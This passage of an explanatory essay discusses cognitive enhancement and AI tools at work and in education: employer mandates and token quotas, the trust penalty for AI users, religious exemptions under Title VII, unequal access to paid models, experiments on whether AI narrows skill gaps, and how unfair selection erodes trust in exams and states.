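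Implants are harder to replace. Surgery can leave scar tissue that rules out a later model, and some implants might work well only if the brain learns to use them in early childhood, as is often true of cochlear implants. But nobody has shown that an implant can make healthy people think better, let alone that such implants would improve every year. Parts of an implant may also be easy to update, as T15's speech decoder was.

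Sparrow suggests that a majority could justifiably restrict enhancements that cannot be updated, for instance by regulating the surgeons who implant them. People who would get an implant if it were allowed might still vote for such a restriction, without contradicting themselves. In the first version of the game, Nina and Omar would each use the aid, but each would also vote for an effective ban because it would leave them with 5 instead of 3.

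### Orders, performance reviews and fear

Some employers now require AI use and measure it crudely. They tell employees to use a certain number of tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process, or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Others set vaguer expectations. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has called AI use a baseline expectation, and Amazon urged its software engineers to use AI when it is useful, according to *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

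The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI in performance reviews but gives them no credit for saving time, according to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026). This may be wise, because such credit would tempt employees to exaggerate. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that some employees already lie about how much AI has helped them.

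Implicit coercion is harder to measure. Osmonbekov cites a Gallup poll in which the share of American employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 to 52% in May 2026. That shows how quickly AI has spread but not how many people were reluctant. A 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association comes closer. In it, 37% of workers worried about falling behind their colleagues if they didn't use AI, though some of them may be keen users worried about losing a tool they like.

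The fear of losing a job for not using AI may have some basis. Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* (2026) cites Gallup data showing that people who don't use AI are significantly more likely to be laid off, especially in technology. But this doesn't prove that anyone was laid off for that reason. People who don't use AI may work in jobs or companies that were already shrinking.

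Students have reported similar pressure. Erler cites studies in which some felt they had to take stimulants to get good grades.

People can feel this pressure even if the aid doesn't work. Hale reported that workers feel they have to use AI even when it slows them down. McEachran (2026) reports in *Faking it* that some exaggerate their AI skills because they are afraid of losing their jobs. Erler makes the same point about stimulants, which students might feel obliged to take just because they believe the drugs raise grades. The natural remedy for students is to tell them the truth about the drugs. At work, the truth isn't enough if the boss counts how many AI tokens each employee uses, because an employee who knows that AI slows her down still has a reason to use it. The employer would have to start judging employees by their work instead of their token use.

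### The cost of being seen to use AI

People who use AI openly may also be trusted less. Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and colleagues ran experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but did not base their decision on the quality of the work. Employees who hadn't used AI had a 68% chance of earning their supervisor's trust, compared with 24% for those who had. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* that this happened even in workplaces that encouraged AI.

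The gap is large, but the experiments isolated the effect of knowing that someone had used AI. A real supervisor who sees good reports every month might stop caring how the employee writes them. The reaction may also depend on how much the supervisor uses AI, as it did with the recruiters in the hiring experiment.

Racine, Sattler and Boehlen (2021), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, raised a similar possibility about drugs. They suggested that people might see users of cognitive enhancers as "weak" or "stupid", but might blame a surgeon who refused one if an operation went badly. They also stressed that there was little evidence about the social effects of enhancement.

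In the first version of the game, a loss of trust that lowered a user's payoff by more than 3 would make both candidates abstain. But supervisors can only distrust AI use that they know about, so someone who uses it secretly still gets the full 8. Meyers and colleagues worry that employees will hide their use for this reason. An employee whose company requires AI may have to show her manager that she uses it when he reviews her performance, even though knowing this may make him trust her reports less.

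### When is the pressure wrong?

Competition has forced useful tools on people before. Someone who couldn't read could once get most jobs, but that changed as more people learned to read and employers came to expect it. Erler makes this argument about computers, using the example of a neo-Luddite, someone who rejects most modern technology. This person wants to be an academic but insists on applying on paper, writing by hand and doing without email. Making special arrangements for him would be kind, but few people would think a university wrong to turn him down. Computers have improved research, medicine and air travel, and Erler thinks these benefits outweigh the pressure to use them. If a safe drug brought similar benefits, the pressure to take it would be no worse.

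One could object that people may have accepted the pressure to use computers too readily, since computers also brought work emails at midnight. Erler answers that this is an objection to the harm computers do, not to the pressure. That seems right, but the argument justifies pressure only if the aid brings real benefits. An employer who sets a quota for AI token use without checking whether AI improves the work can't appeal to that argument.

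Health risks are the clearest reason to object to pressing people to use an aid. Long-term use of amphetamines can cause addiction, psychosis and heart problems, and Erler thinks it would be wrong to press doctors or air traffic controllers to accept these risks. If students really needed such drugs to keep up, this might even justify banning the drugs. An AI assistant poses no comparable danger to the body, but an implant carries the risks of surgery.

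Pressure to use an aid can also be wrong because the aid helps people tolerate conditions they should not have to tolerate. Erler imagines a pill that makes people need only four hours' sleep and lose interest in their friends and families, so that a working week of over 100 hours becomes normal. Erler would respond by limiting working hours, as the European Union does with its average limit of 48 hours a week. This would protect people who don't want the pill without the need for drug tests. An employer could do something similar with AI by raising targets until staff can meet them only by submitting AI output unchecked. A sensible protection would be to lower the targets so that staff have time to check it.

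Using an aid may also erode a worker's skills, although the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. This is a particular worry when an employer requires the aid, because the employer gets the extra output now, while the employee may have to find her next job with weaker skills.

Much also depends on what else people can do. Erler distinguishes pressure that people can reasonably resist, because they have acceptable alternatives, from pressure that they can't. A programmer who dislikes AI isn't badly off when her employer requires it if plenty of other firms will hire her to work without it. But if those firms adopt the same rule one by one, she may eventually have to use AI or leave her profession, even though her own employer's rule hasn't changed.

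### Who can refuse?

Erler would give legal protection to people for whom an enhancer is medically dangerous, perhaps including payments similar to disability benefits. People who refuse because of their beliefs or preferences would have to rely on their employers' goodwill.

American law is more generous to some believers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act requires employers to accommodate sincerely held religious beliefs, including nontheistic ones. In May 2026 Erin Maus, a software engineer and Unitarian Universalist, got a religious exemption from using AI at work. David Durman, an administrator at the University of Kentucky, followed her example and asked for one in August. He is a Humanist and believes that handing decisions to AI weakens people's responsibility for their choices. The university didn't require AI, but he wanted an exemption before it did. The university met him and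 his lawyer to discuss whether his beliefs were sincere, and agreed to his request on 25 September.

An employer can refuse an exemption that would cause undue hardship. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Groff v. DeJoy*, this has meant substantial costs, not minor inconvenience. Those costs are likely to rise as AI improves. If an exempt programmer takes a week over a task her colleagues finish in a day, her employer will have a much stronger case for refusing. Courts have not yet weighed these costs in either exemption. As Nugent (2026) pointed out in *The right to not use AI at work*, neither sets a precedent, because the employer agreed in both cases.

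The law also protects people based on the kind of objection they have, which may have little to do with how much AI would harm them. Title VII doesn't cover personal preferences or political and economic views. A Humanist who thinks AI weakens moral responsibility may qualify, but a translator who fears it will weaken her French probably won't, even though she might have a better reason to refuse.

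Even a successful claim mainly protects people from being ordered to use AI. Durman's exemption means the university can't make him use it, but if a colleague uses AI to do twice as much work just as well, the university may still have a good reason to promote that colleague over him.

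## Could unequal access to AI weaken trust in selection and social stability?

Some people go without AI because they object to it, but many more have a weak version, or none, because of their income or where they live. If access decides who passes exams and gets jobs, the people who lose out may stop trusting examiners and employers, and perhaps the government. There is good evidence that access is unequal and that AI changes how well people perform, but the effects of unequal access on society are much more speculative.

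### Who can get the best models

AI companies offer free chatbots but reserve their strongest models for people who pay. In January 2026, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month and ChatGPT Pro $200, and OpenAI launched a cheaper plan, Go, worldwide, according to iDrop News' *OpenAI Breaks the $20 Barrier with New ChatGPT Go Tier*. Go later included GPT-5.6 Luna but not the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Go promotion India*. Anthropic's free plan doesn't include its Fable models. Notebookcheck reported in September 2026 that people on Anthropic's $20 plan had to pay extra for any use of them.

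These prices are much harder to afford in some countries than in others. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, give the minimum wage and exchange rate for Argentina in late 2025. At those rates, a minimum-wage worker had to work about 17 hours to earn the price of a $20 subscription, and about a month for a $200 one. An American on the federal minimum wage could earn $20 in under three hours.

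According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), an estimated 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North (roughly the richer countries) used generative AI at all in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported second-quarter figures of 28.8% and 16.2% in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), and said the gap was widening. The gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but use grew by about 5% in both groups, so people in the North were still about 1.8 times as likely to use AI.

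National income explains only part of this. The United States ranked 21st in the second quarter, with 33.0%, while the United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%. Anthropic found that a country with 1% more income per head tends to use Claude 0.7% more per head. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) uses Anthropic's data to argue that this pattern does not hold in middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives.

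Teachers' AI training also differs between schools. In *Artificial advantage?*, written for the Sutton Trust, a charity that campaigns on social mobility, Latham and Montacute (2025) found that 45% of private school teachers in England had received formal AI training, compared with 21% of state school teachers. Tes reported that the figure was 26% in state schools with the most affluent pupils and 18% in those with the least affluent. A trained teacher doesn't guarantee that pupils will use AI well, but pupils whose parents cannot teach them to use it probably depend more on the school.

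### Does AI narrow gaps or widen them?

In most early experiments, AI helped weaker workers more. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 professionals writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT wrote faster and better, and the people who had written worst beforehand gained most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30% or more, while the most experienced agents hardly improved.

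An experiment by Nicholas Otis and colleagues had the opposite result. They gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser and found no average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did better with it, and those who had been struggling did worse.

These studies used models that are now long out of date, and most of them compared people in the same job, who tend to have similar schooling. To study a wider range of people, Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 Argentine adults in late 2025 to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Some participants had little or no schooling beyond high school, and others had completed most or all of a further course. Randomly selected members of each group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

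The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher without AI, but only 0.139 higher with it, about a quarter of the original gap. Less educated people with AI scored 1.242 standard deviations above similar people without it, which put them well ahead of more educated people without AI. If an employer set this task as an unsupervised test and only some applicants had a good assistant, the results would depend more on who had the assistant than on who had more education.

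Other recent work is less encouraging. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where the best agents got worse when they used AI. They took longer to reply, and more of their customers immediately tried again. This also narrows the gap between agents, but by lowering the performance of the best.

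### Why weaker workers gain in some jobs and stronger ones in others

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten experiments. Seven found that AI reduced inequality between workers, and three found that AI increased it. The paper explains the difference with a simple model in which a job consists of several tasks, each worker has a level of skill at each task, and workers hand a task to AI only if AI does it better than they do.

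Suppose a job consists of analysis and writing, and

*output = √(analysis × writing)*

Hana scores 9 at both and Leo scores 4 at both. The AI can write but cannot analyse. As it improves, their output changes like this:

| AI's writing skill | Hana's output | Leo's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Leo benefits first, because the AI replaces his poor writing while Hana's writing is still as good as the AI's. Once the AI writes better than both of them, Hana's better analysis makes the excellent writing worth more to her, and the gap grows again. An experiment run when the AI's skill was 9 would have found that AI reduces inequality, and a policy based on that result would be wrong a few years later. But the *ratio* between them stays at 1.5 after the first improvement, so whether inequality rises again depends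 on how one measures it.

The stronger worker can also benefit first. Suppose a worker's output is the geometric mean of their analysis and writing scores. If Hana scores 16 at analysis and 4 at writing, and Leo scores 4 and 9, their outputs are 8 and 6. An AI that writes at level 9 raises Hana's output to 12 and leaves Leo's at 6, so the gap triples. If AI did both tasks better than either of them, their outputs would be equal.

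The model assumes that people know when the AI is better than they are, and the Kenyan entrepreneurs apparently didn't. They asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise needed to tell good AI output from bad. They expect AI to widen gaps where users have to judge the output themselves, because weaker users know less about the subject, and to narrow gaps where someone has already separated the good from the bad. The customer-support study fits this, because its assistant had learned from successful agents' conversations.

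*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 professionals who had an AI agent and 30 minutes to attempt a task that a large American company had used to hire data scientists. The task was to predict which employees would leave, but the data didn't record who had left. Without guidance, the agent made up a measure of leaving from columns such as working hours, then predicted that measure from the same columns. The resulting accuracy of around 90% was therefore meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this mistake. People who knew little data science tended to let the agent make the important decisions and struggled to evaluate the result. Experts checked more but finished less, so an employer who rewarded complete-looking work might have hired the wrong people.

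Skill in using AI may be separate from skill in the subject. In a randomised experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people's ability to get useful answers from the model and check them predicted how much they gained from AI while teaching themselves a technical subject, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. Free subscriptions may therefore not be enough to give everyone the benefits of AI. A person with poor grades could still benefit greatly if somebody taught them to use it.

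### An elite that looks after itself

Some philosophers fear that unequal access would affect politics as well as who gets which job, because a privileged group that could think better than everyone else might use that advantage to shape politics in its favour. Will Jefferson, Thomas Douglas, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu address this objection in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*. They discuss drugs and brain stimulation, but most of their reasoning would apply to AI too.

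Their own view is that enhancement could make people better citizens. The argument has four steps:

1. Enhanced people learn more from the same education.
2. Some of what they learn concerns politics, or helps them follow it.
3. Better-informed people are more tolerant, more likely to vote and more willing to take part in community life.
4. A country with more such citizens governs itself better and holds together better.

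It is doubtful whether AI assistants satisfy the condition about learning. When Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked questions about the business problem, less educated people who had used it did slightly better than those who hadn't, by 0.171 standard deviations. But in an experiment on high-school mathematics, pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse in the exam once they lost it. Someone who asks an assistant about tax policy may be no better informed a week later.

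The claim about tolerance and voting rests mainly on studies of education. Jefferson and colleagues recognise that a correlation could arise because politically active families also produce well-educated children, so they cite research that tried to isolate the effect of schooling. One study, by Kevin Milligan and colleagues, found a strong effect on voting in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. School also makes children spend years with people unlike themselves. This contact might increase tolerance more than knowledge does, and neither a pill nor a chatbot can provide it. Jefferson and colleagues also admit in a footnote that clever people can use their intelligence to defend their prejudices.

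Critics could point out that millions of people have taken stimulants such as Ritalin for decades while civic life, by some measures, declined. Jefferson and colleagues answer that doctors mostly gave the drugs to children to improve their behaviour, not to help them learn about politics, and that other social changes may have hidden any benefit. Both explanations are possible, but neither is evidence of a benefit.

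Jefferson and colleagues answer the concern about an elite by arguing that governments could spread enhancement more evenly, and that cleverer citizens may also be more cooperative. They add that different groups often want the same things. For example, a well-informed group that campaigns for sound economic management helps nearly everyone.

This is true of inflation but not of everything. Suppose residents of a rich district use the best AI models to write 400 well-argued objections to a homeless hostel, and the council builds it in a poorer district instead. The rich district's political skill has helped nobody else. Jefferson and colleagues are probably right that the country would be better run if every group became better informed. But that is an argument for giving enhancement to every group, and it offers little reassurance about a country where only one group has it.

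### When success looks like a choice

The philosopher Michael Sandel worries that enhancement would weaken solidarity, and with it support for the welfare state. Successful people today can see that much of their talent is luck, he argues, and this gives them a reason to share with the less lucky. If people could choose their abilities, the successful would blame those who failed for not enhancing themselves.

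Jefferson and colleagues reply that many people could not afford enhancement, and that nobody is responsible for the genes their parents selected. Sandel mainly discusses this genetic kind of enhancement. Successful people might still blame others for not being enhanced, but Jefferson and colleagues see no reason to expect this mistake without evidence, and Sandel offers none.

In experiments unrelated to AI, the economist Alexander Cappelen and colleagues had Americans decide whether to redistribute money from a lucky person to an unlucky one. Participants accepted more inequality if the unlucky person had made a choice, even an almost meaningless one between two similar gambles. People seem ready to hold others responsible for choices that gave them little control.

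Sandel's argument also fits AI better than genetic enhancement. Adults decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, and the free versions let a successful person say that anyone could have done the same. The Argentine on the minimum wage could not have had the same model, but whoever blames them may not know that. Jefferson and colleagues themselves accept that someone who refuses a safe enhancement for a frivolous reason is partly responsible for the consequences.

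AI could also make success look *less* deserved. People tend to give less credit for success achieved with a cognitive enhancer. A manager who knows that an AI model wrote her winning proposal may find it harder to believe she earned her salary on merit alone. Nobody has tested whether this reaction is stronger than the opposite one. Either way, as Jefferson and colleagues say, a loss of solidarity would not settle the matter by itself, because it would have to be weighed against other harms.

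### What happens when people stop trusting an exam

No country has yet had serious unrest over unequal access to AI, so the evidence on social stability is indirect. In the closest cases, people came to believe an exam or hiring system was unfair for other reasons.

In May 2024 about 2.3 million people sat India's entrance exam for medical schools, competing for just over 100,000 places. Police in Bihar soon made arrests over a leaked paper. When the results came out in June, 67 candidates had full marks, and the public learned that the testing agency had given 1,563 people extra marks for lost time. Students protested in several cities and demanded a new exam. The Supreme Court accepted that the paper had leaked in two cities and that about 155 students seemed to have benefited, but it found no sign of a nationwide leak and let the results stand.

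Even if all 155 had won places, they would have taken less than 0.2% of the total. But the candidates who protested in June couldn't have known that, and each had reason to wonder whether a cheat had taken their place. That month the government also cancelled a qualifying exam for university teachers, a day after about 900,000 people had sat it. Investigators later concluded that a screenshot of the supposedly leaked paper was fake. Trust can therefore collapse even when there is very little cheating, which matters if AI makes cheating hard to detect. The Korean accountancy candidate who thought it naive to assume that nobody had cheated was in a similar position.

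The Indian protesters still believed in exams, since they wanted another one. Protests in Bangladesh the same summer went much further. A court restored a rule that reserved 30% of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 war of independence, and students who wanted selection by merit protested. The Supreme Court cut the quota to 5% in July, but by then security forces had killed many protesters. The movement turned against the government, and the prime minister fled in August. Unfair selection started the protests, but they might well have ended in July if security forces had not killed protesters.

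The best historical study concerns China, which in 1905 abolished the exam that had selected its officials for some 1,300 years. The economists Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia compared 262 prefectures, each of which had a quota of successful candidates. Where the quota had been larger relative to the population, people were more likely to join revolutionary groups after the exam was abolished, and uprisings were more common in 1911, the year before the last emperor abdicated. Ambitious people who lose their means of advancement may turn against the state. But the Chinese candidates lost the exam entirely, which is a greater loss than having to compete with people who have better AI tools.

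Surveys suggest the same thing but show less about causes. Sonja Zmerli and Juan Carlos Castillo found that Latin Americans who considered their country's income distribution unfair trusted its political institutions less. The causation could run the other way, since people who already distrust the government are likely to think everything it runs is unfair. People also don't always notice unfairness. Jonathan Mijs found that people in more unequal countries were more likely to believe that hard work leads to success.

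Unequal access to AI subscriptions is probably more like private tutoring than like a leaked exam paper. Tutoring gives richer children an advantage in exams worldwide, and people resent it but rarely riot over it, perhaps because it is legal and everyone knows about it. Secret AI use in an exam that bans AI is much more like a leak. If so, an exam board worried about public trust should put more effort into catching hidden devices than into equalising access to subscriptions, even though unequal access may affect more candidates.

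### Public provision, common tools and more routes

Governments could pay for AI as they pay for schoolbooks. In 2025 Estonia launched a programme to give AI tools and training to about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils. At list price, $20 monthly subscriptions for a million pupils would cost $240 million a year and $200 subscriptions would cost $2.4 billion, so a poor country might afford only the weaker model. Companies already subsidise some access, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* presents advertising as a way to keep its free and cheap plans available.

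Jefferson and colleagues see a case for subsidising enhancements that make people better citizens, because other people benefit too. But they also urge caution because people disagree about which qualities the state should promote, requiring enhancement could violate citizens' rights, and a state that endorses safe products may also encourage risky ones. Elfferich (2021), in *Social Justice Theories as the Basis for Public Policy*, argues for making enhancing drugs available to people with lower cognitive capacities. These people seem to benefit most from the drugs, while people who already perform well gain little or even get worse. The case for targeting AI this way is weaker, because AI sometimes helps strong performers more.

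Help with judging AI output may matter as much as having a subscription. Dang and Nguyen studied a first-year economics course at a British university, where a named tutor checked AI-generated podcasts and study guides before students saw them. Average marks rose by 2.34 out of 50, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the bottom fifth of students. The evidence is modest, because the two year groups had 85 students each and the average gain weakened when the researchers left out the lowest marks from the earlier year. No comparison group received unchecked AI materials, so the gain might have come from having extra revision notes of any kind. In Anand and Idan's experiment, giving people maps of the main concepts also made their results less unequal.

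Examiners and employers could instead supply the same AI to everyone during a test, but this wouldn't equalise candidates' skill in using it. In Ma and colleagues' study, experts and novices used the same agent very differently. Employers would want a test to show this difference if the job requires that kind of judgement. Otherwise, supplying the same AI removes the unfair advantage of better access but still favours candidates who are better at using it.

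The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls an exam that everyone must pass to reach a good career a "bottleneck", and argues that societies should open more ways around it. Medical schools, for example, could admit some students through nursing or after a second degree. Rejected candidates would then have less reason to despair of the system, and a leaked paper or unfair advantage would do less damage. But richer families can use AI on every route, and some alternatives to exams, such as personal statements and portfolios, are easier to produce with AI than an exam script. In Indian medicine, more routes would still leave more than 20 candidates for every place unless the government paid for more places.
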